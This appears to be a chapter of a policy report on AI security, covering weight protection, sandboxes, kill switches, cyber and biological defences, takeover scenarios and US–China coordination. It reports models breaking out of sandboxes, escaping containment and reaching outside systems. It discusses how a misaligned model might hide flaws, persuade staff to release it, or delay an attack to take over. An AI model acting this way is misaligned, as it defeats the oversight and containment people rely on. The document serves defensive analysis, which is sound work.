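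Competition can also make models harder to interpret, because a company that rejects a more capable architecture whose reasoning is harder to follow may lose customers to one that adopts it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not make AI harder for people to scrutinise. No company can guarantee this alone, and companies can't easily check whether their rivals are doing it, because most methods for examining a model's internals require access to its weights.

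Even shared access would do little to prevent Critch's flash war, because neither warning system has a hidden aim to find. Interpretability might help officers understand why a system raised a false alarm, but only if they had time to investigate before responding.

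## Protecting and containing models

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model can correct or shut down only the copies it controls. Anyone who has copied the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. People call security robust because the same barriers hinder a foreign intelligence service that wants to catch up, a criminal who wants help with an attack, and a misaligned model that tries to copy itself to outside computers. In each case the weights, which are a very large file, have to leave the developer's network, so the developer can guard against that transfer without predicting who will attempt it.

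One such barrier is a limit on outgoing data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the weights of the most capable models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the weights fill two terabytes, a full copy would take about 27 minutes to leave over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it would take 185 days, which gives staff many chances to notice. These times are the same whether a spy, a bribed employee or the model itself is sending the data. The slower connection can still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, which may be enough for a model used only by the company's researchers, but not for one with millions of customers.

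### Keeping a thief out and keeping a model in

Unlike a thief, a model starts inside, with access to computers that its developer has given it so that it can work. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against such a model to overlap substantially with those against states, but their first draft includes no measures specific to misaligned AI.

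The main way to contain a model is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach.

| Measure | Effect on an outside thief | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings and vetted staff | Makes burglary and bribery harder | Little, unless the model needs a human accomplice |
| Encrypting stored weights | Makes a stolen disk useless | Little, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model |
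| Limit on outgoing data | Slows copying | Slows copying |
| Sandbox with few permissions | Little | Limits what the model can reach |
| Monitoring the model's actions | Little | Can reveal an attempt to escape |
| Central halt | None on a copy already stolen | Stops the copies inside |

A company that is well protected against spies could still lose control of its own model, and the model can also do damage without leaving the company's systems. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and government. One of the tasks these people considered most cost-effective was working out how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them.

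### The five security levels

Most discussions of how well a company protects its models use the five security levels (SL) from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024). The report defines each level by the strongest attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
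| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from one co-author's security company, reports that the RAND researchers considered 38 distinct kinds of attack. An AI company has to defend against all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

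The top level is far beyond normal business security. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. To stop such an attacker, a company would disconnect its research network from the internet, run only approved and signed code near the weights, shield rooms against stray radio signals and require two people to authorise critical operations. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

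### How secure leading developers are in 2026

Developers tend to describe their security in their own terms, so their claims are hard to place on RAND's scale. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, adopted in 2025, was meant to stop most attackers but not states that specifically target the company. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 cites the general security certifications ISO 27001 and SOC 2, along with encrypted weights and approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Such certifications show that a company manages security systematically, but not which attackers it could stop.

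*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the first day of its limited release. The group could use the model, but this is less serious than having the weights because Anthropic could still cut off access.

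Companies' earlier plans did not promise SL5 in time either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and that it did not seem on track to do so before AI dramatically sped up AI research. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, even for AI that could fully automate that research. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can counter the threat from states on its own, and that governments should share classified intelligence and help pay. They disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, but Thiergart and colleagues also expect that companies may need government help.

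### Testing whether models stay inside

Anthropic tests containment by giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The difference between the two newest models is too small to mean much.

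These percentages count only cases in which a model used what it found. Models look outside the sandbox much more often. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases where something there would help them finish the task. Simple measures, including telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced this by up to 96%. This suggests that many models cross the boundary to complete a task, and either haven't been told the rule against it or don't take it into account. A model that was trying to escape would have no reason to stop when someone explained the rules. Mythos 5.2's low score is weaker evidence because the model often suspects it is being tested.

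Even a low rate matters when a company runs many agents. If one sandbox in a thousand had a comparable weakness, a model given a million tasks would have a thousand chances to exploit one. At a rate of 3.1%, it would do so 31 times.

Both leading American AI companies have had containment failures. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

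OpenAI has since separated its riskier work from the internet and reduced the permissions that stay active when nobody needs them, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In October it also ended live internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). That month, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They may find holes that people would miss, but a misaligned model could choose not to report the most useful one.

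OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, output stops too. This design matters because an earlier kill switch failed in September, when a model escaped a restricted environment and OpenAI paused training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. At 1 gigabit per second, a model could send about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, or 0.2% of the two-terabyte file in the earlier example. But the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, and noticing the problem could take far longer.

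### Whether the barrier outlasts the model's growth

Security can give developers more time in a fast takeover. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American company's model weights, which removes much of the lead the company might have used to make its AI safer. Containment could also give staff time to examine a system before it can act outside its controlled environment.

Both benefits depend on having the barrier ready before the model that needs it. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so. They designed it mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI expects to achieve that by 2028, so the protection could arrive after the system it was meant for. Models could also improve a lot during the six months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a company that decided to activate SL5 when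 its models could handle 27-hour tasks would finish when they could handle 86-hour ones. If horizons doubled every month, they would grow 64-fold over the same period.

More capable models are also better at finding flaws in the sandbox that contains them. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's tests on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Defenders can use the same skill to repair the sandbox first, so containment may hold as long as they find and fix flaws faster than the contained model can exploit them.

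A superhuman system might get around its containment without exploiting a flaw in it. It could persuade someone to let it out, or write code for its successor that staff use without fully understanding. A barrier around the weights can't stop people from acting on the model's output.

### Systems that people let in

Security does little against a gradual takeover because the AI systems that replace workers and officials are deployed with permission. For example, a model that a bank buys to assess loans can replace loan officers without being stolen or leaving its sandbox.

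In a gradual takeover, a central halt would still work technically, but using it becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the systems. OpenAI can stop a research job and lose some research. If a government stopped the AI that paid pensions and ran hospitals, it would need enough trained people to do that work, and a gradual takeover would leave too few. Better containment could speed up such a takeover by making organisations more comfortable giving AI sensitive work.

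### Ways around a well-guarded model

When many developers have comparable AI, rivals can still get similar capabilities even if one company protects its weights. They can download an open model, which may be only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. They can also use distillation, training their own model on another model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets a company must protect, but a company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's outputs.

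Rivals can also discover the same methods or steal them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 kinds of attack on the ideas behind AI progress and notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of these ideas. The limit on outgoing data would not prevent this kind of theft, because at 1 megabit per second, a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would leave in about a quarter of a second.

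Weight security can delay a rival only for as long as the fastest of these routes would take. If a rival could match a model through its own research in six months, even perfect protection of the weights would delay it by no more than six months. That delay may still be worthwhile, particularly if defenders use the time. In the flash war scenario, security also makes it harder for hackers to tamper with a warning system and cause a false alarm.

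### Deterrence that depends on weak security

One theory of how to prevent a dangerous race relies on rivals being able to break through each other's security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to dominate through AI threatens its rivals even if it fails. If it loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to impose its will on the others. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none will make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues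 call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The same strategy calls for strong information security to keep advanced models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues can reconcile this with leaving companies open to sabotage by a superpower because the two aims involve different attackers. A company at SL3 on RAND's scale could stop most criminals but not a superpower's sabotage.

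SL5 would upset that arrangement. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep AI systems running when a state tries to disable them, as well as keep them secret. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. If these proposals were carried out, rivals would lose their covert options first. Deterrence could survive, because an air gap doesn't stop a missile, but a rival that could once have secretly spoiled a training run would have to choose between accepting the project and starting an open conflict. It might also strike before the defences were finished.

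Critics also doubt that rivals would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre where an intelligence explosion was under way might look from outside like any other busy data centre. Better algorithms could also let a state use a smaller, hidden facility. Letting rivals see into data centres would help, but good security depends partly on secrecy, and a state that planned to break out would have the most reason to keep rivals from looking.

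A large prize also makes deterrence harder. Suppose a state's project costs *C*, would be worth *V* if it succeeded, and would be stopped by rivals with probability *s*. If the state would lose only its investment to sabotage, trying is worthwhile whenever (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *C*. If *V* is ten times *C*, rivals need to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the state. Nuclear deterrence can work with a lower probability of retaliation because an attacker risks losing its cities. States could strengthen MAIM by threatening wider retaliation, but that would also make a mistaken accusation more dangerous.

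## Defences in cyberspace, biology and infrastructure

Security inside an AI company no longer helps once a thief has copied its model, the model has escaped, or a rival has released one with the same abilities. The harm then depends on what the model can reach in the rest of the world. Fixing flaws in common software, checking orders for dangerous DNA, and making sure people can run power grids by hand all help against both hostile AIs and hostile people, because both need many of the same weaknesses.

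### Safety without knowing the attacker

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this strategy defensive acceleration in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up work on technologies that favour defence over attack and don't give more power to a central authority, since that authority may itself be the danger. The aim is to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

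*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a dangerous model, rules for developers become less effective. Society can still make harmful uses harder to attempt (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can keep staff contact details private, let only a few employees open sensitive files, and plant misleading documents so that a thief can't trust what they steal.

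People with quite different forecasts support this strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who centre their approach on society's resilience, expect slow change, while Buterin takes the danger of superintelligence seriously.

### Proving that software can't crash

Developers often look for flaws with fuzz tests, in which they run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. These tests cover only the inputs used, and a 1,000-byte file can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ forms. Formal verification proves mathematically that no input can cause a given failure. Until recently, this was too slow for most software. Experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

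In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into precise mathematical statements for Claude to prove. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 of these tests, for every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each machine instruction, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed.

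When a proof is too long for anyone to read, a small program called a proof checker can still test every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Proofs are therefore one of the few kinds of work that people can safely accept from an AI they don't trust.

People still have to check that the right thing has been proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model of the software and specification of what the software should do. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V chip running one task at a time, whereas most phones and servers use other chips and run many tasks at once. The proofs also rule out crashes and memory errors but not every other flaw, so a login program could satisfy them and still accept the wrong password.

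*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with small, widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and planning how people will adopt the verified versions. Larger systems, and those that must be secured sooner, need other defences.

### The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere

Most software will depend on patches for years. After an AI model reports a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it, maintainers have to write and release a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the later steps. The table compares Anthropic's figures for open-source software in May, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

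| Flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between these dates, while the number of reported but unfixed flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports came in. Some of the reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. But of Claude's findings that outside firms did review, 94% were real.

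Large projects can patch flaws much faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

A released patch protects only the machines that install it, and it can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch in each 30-day period. If an attacker needs 60 days to build an attack, a quarter of the machines will still be vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts the work to one day, 98% will be. To reduce that to a quarter, half of the remaining machines would have to install the patch every 12 hours.

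### Offence, defence and the attacks of autumn 2026

The offence–defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders achieve more with the same effort. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one opening. If a company has 100 systems and each has an independent 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. Attackers can also ignore the law, while a defender who finds a flaw in someone else's server needs the owner's permission to repair it.

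Defenders can check code before they release it, and one repair to a shared library can protect everyone who updates. They may also have better AI than attackers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using frontier models to fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them. But the best open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. At the pace in the table, maintainers would fix about 400 to 700 of the reported flaws in that time.

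Attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, but defence often has no such signal. A bad patch or firewall rule can also cause the outage that defenders want to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action.

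In early November, officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that security professionals use to test their own networks. Martin adds that one of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. According to the NCSC, such programs work faster and search more thoroughly than unaided human attackers, and they cost little to run.

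The NCSC found that the attacks it saw used no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. These findings may not hold for long. By 1 December, two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without the help of a planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). The NCSC now advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

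### Screening, detecting and blocking a virus

Anyone who wants to start a pandemic needs a pathogen, and many ways of getting one involve ordering DNA from a company that makes it. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who is buying. Several of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and delays to legitimate orders that resemble something dangerous. A buyer can get around screening by finding a supplier that doesn't do it, or by designing a sequence that resembles no known dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists screening as an example of a resilience measure, but describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

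Growing a virus takes laboratory skill as well as the right DNA. Hong et al. (February 2026) tested how much AI helps with that skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

The result suggests that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for beginners, but a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect. If 10% of novices succeeded without AI and 15% with it, two groups of about 76 people would have roughly 8 and 11 successes, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The trial also didn't test trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

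Other defences work after a virus has been released. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. In his scenario, wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, filters clean the air in most buildings, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

Such partial measures can together shrink an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and filters reduce that by 40%, to 1.8. If 60% of infected people then take precautions that prevent 80% of their remaining transmission, each infected person infects 0.94 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would have infected six others, the same measures leave the average at 1.9, and the virus keeps spreading.

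Filters and masks work against a new virus, whereas Buterin's testers need its genetic sequence first. Filters also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so they are useful even if no attack happens. The costs are considerable, because owners have to install and run filters in millions of buildings and governments have to stockpile enough good masks in advance.

For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises at RAND with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. Their policy advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only amplified them, and on whether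 they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Early warning would be useful either way, but the exercises didn't test how well any surveillance system works.

### Keeping power and water running

Infrastructure operators can prepare for attacks that get through. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder who breaks into the office email can't reach the controls of a water pump. Manual fallback lets trained staff run the equipment without its computers. Preparing for recovery includes keeping spare parts and clean copies of software, and rehearsing a plan for restarting.

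In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The operators sent crews to work the switches by hand and restored power within hours. Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. A hospital's backup power has to last until the grid restarts, so three days of fuel is enough if restarting takes two days but not if it takes ten.

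These measures would be useful even without a hostile AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems that leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life.

Spare capacity and trained staff look like waste in a year when nothing goes wrong. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Buterin proposes making the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over liable for the catastrophe that follows. That would give companies a reason to pay for defences now, but less reason to prepare for the worst cases if they expect those to bankrupt them anyway.

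### A rapid attack and a delayed strike

In a fast takeover, the value of these defences depends partly on when the AI attacks. A system that has just escaped from its developer has to use whatever weaknesses it can find in other people's computers and laboratories. It may be far better than people at hacking but not much better at long-term planning. It might also attack before it is sure of winning, because its developer is about to replace it. Patches, verified code and DNA screening would all make such an attack harder.

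Some AI systems, like those in the second half of Christiano's essay, may do useful work for years before attempting a takeover. By then they may have legitimate passwords for banks and power plants, so patching software wouldn't keep them out. Segmentation would limit how much of the network each system could damage, and manual fallback would let people keep essential services running after switching the systems off.

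Better defences against a rapid attack could persuade a hostile system to wait. The delay helps if people use it to discover the system's aims or restrict its access, but if they give it more work in the meantime, the later attack will be more dangerous.

Critics object that a far superior AI would find a route that nobody had thought to close. If a takeover takes five steps and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each one, it succeeds 59% of the time. Defences that cut the chance at each step to 70% reduce this to 17%. But if the AI finds a one-step route with a 90% chance of success, it will take that route instead, and the defences on the first will make no difference.

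Defenders can reply that an unfamiliar route is usually harder for the attacker. Inventing a new weapon, for example, requires physical experiments, which Luuk argues take time however intelligent the system is. Every extra week and every human accomplice gives people another chance to notice. This argument is good for systems somewhat more capable than their defenders, but much weaker if the new route is purely digital or the system can talk people into helping.

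There may also be too little time to build the defences, which Buterin found the most convincing criticism of defensive acceleration. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people can't rely on speeding up defence alone and may also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

### Defences that rivals share

In a multipolar scenario, rivals can share many defences without giving each other a weapon. A repaired open-source library protects hospitals in both China and the United States, and a filter stops a virus whichever laboratory it came from. Verified software and segmented networks could also protect military warning systems from hackers, but not from a false alarm caused by a faulty sensor. They would not help against Critch's production web, because that scenario involves no attack.

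States also have reasons to leave some weaknesses unfixed. An intelligence agency that wants to spy on a rival may keep a software flaw secret, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. Defence can also make attack more attractive. A country that had secretly vaccinated its population would have less to fear from releasing a virus, so its rivals would have reason to be alarmed. The open-source vaccines that Buterin favours would reduce this danger, because every country could make them.

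### Whether AI defence creates dependence

A gradual takeover involves no break-in to stop, and defence could be one of the jobs that people hand over to AI. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon thinks such agents are not yet ready for organisations to rely on. But if attacks come at machine speed, organisations that wait for a person to approve each response may suffer more breaches. Once AI runs the defences, officials have a strong reason never to switch it off, because doing so would leave the country open to attack. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar trap in oversight, where people come to rely on AI auditors because AI produces work too complex for people to check.

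Some defences create more dependence on AI than others. Air filters and masks need no AI, while an AI that guards a network has to keep running. People can switch off an AI after it has written a proof, and the proof remains valid. But the proof needs updating when the software changes, and few organisations could update 180 million lines of proof without AI.

Manual fallback helps most against a gradual takeover, because it preserves people's ability to do the work themselves. A utility that runs its plant by hand for a few days each year keeps its staff trained and learns whether it can still manage without AI. The exercise becomes more expensive as AI takes over more of the work, and competitors that skip it will have lower costs. Regulators could require every utility to take part. Bernardi and colleagues similarly suggest limiting automated decisions in high-stakes roles until trials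 have shown that the systems are trustworthy. But being able to run a plant by hand would not restore the bargaining power that people lose when employers no longer need them.

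## Building international coordination before a crisis

A country can patch its software, filter its air and train its power engineers on its own. But an escaped model or an engineered virus crosses borders, and stopping it could depend on another government shutting down servers, or explaining a strange event, within hours. Governments can prepare for this before they agree on what to do about AI. They need coordination capacity, which consists of shared facts, channels for urgent contact, common technical standards, trained officials, and ways of checking each other's claims that both sides trust.

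Nuclear testing shows that this capacity doesn't depend on a treaty. In 1976, scientists from both sides of the Cold War began designing a worldwide network of earthquake sensors to detect underground explosions. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed twenty years later. The treaty still isn't in force because several countries haven't ratified it, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's tests.

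### The first days of an emergency

Suppose a model escapes from a company in California, copies itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and breaks into networks to get more computing power. Officials in Beijing see American software attacking Chinese companies. The most urgent thing for American officials to tell them is that nobody in Washington ordered the attack. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI took five days to explain that its own agents were responsible, and five days of uncertainty between two nuclear powers would be far more dangerous.

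The people who receive the message also have to find it believable. They will probably take the warning seriously if scientists in both countries already agree that models can copy themselves. Otherwise, it may sound like a cover story.

Cloud companies then have to find the copies. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would help, but a model could defeat a simple one by changing a single weight. Governments therefore also need a common way to describe how the model behaves. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, describes what happens without common standards. According to the essay, one flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and conflicting national rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. The essay doesn't name the model, so the case is hard to check.

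Each government also needs officials who know who has the legal authority to order a cloud company to disconnect a customer in the middle of the night. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find out. Girven describes a RAND crisis scenario that different groups played six times. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for help. The groups repeatedly found that they needed credible technical verification, quick threat analysis and the ability to act fast.

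Within days of the escape, the Chinese government would want proof that the Americans had shut down every copy they controlled, and the US government would want proof that nobody in China had kept one. The escaped weights would be valuable to any rival, so a warning about where the copies are running would also show rivals where to steal them.

### International bodies in December 2026

| Body | What it can do | Limit in an emergency |
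|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Run joint tests and compare methods | China is not a founding member |
| International AI Safety Report | Give governments a common summary of the science | Full editions appear about once a year |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise the science for all UN members | Reports yearly and doesn't investigate incidents |
| UN global dialogue | Bring all governments together | Meets once a year |
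| US–China incident channel | Let the two governments warn each other | No published list of incidents that require a warning |

The network of institutes began in 2024 with the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Its members have tested models together to find out why their results differ, which is useful groundwork for common standards. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on advisers nominated by about thirty countries, including China, and deliberately recommends no policies.

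The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel and the dialogue in August 2025. A month later, an American official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, stresses the UN's central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). But 青原 acknowledges that the UN has struggled to coordinate the many competing forums. China added another in 2026 when it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

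These bodies mostly supply shared facts and standards. Only the US–China channel is meant for emergencies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments had already cooperated a little on AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, held talks in Geneva and agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The study also compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how AI systems work. However, the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before the change of US administration.

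In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Days later, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up the system and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

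In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

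Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, but reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Neither account of the meeting describes a session of the November dialogue or a test of the channel.

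Trump's own position is harder to pin down because news reports differ on a key word. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". He might still accept strict rules negotiated with Beijing alone if he opposes only globalist regulation, but probably not if he opposes any robust regulation.

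Chinese statements also differ. 青原 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop aims of its own during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reported in October that Beijing had dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Both views are compatible with a hotline but could lead to very different positions on limiting AI development.

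### A game between two states

Limits are difficult to agree on even when both states want them. The invented numbers below show how much one state values each outcome.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. Each also prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, because the winner might lose control of its AI. But the worst outcome for either state is to hold back while the other races.

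Let *q* be the probability that the other state will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is above one half. Two states that would both honour an agreement can therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret race early enough for the other state to catch up, so that both end up with 1. Holding back is then the better choice when *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/2. If *p* is 80%, a state needs only a little more than 10% confidence in its rival.

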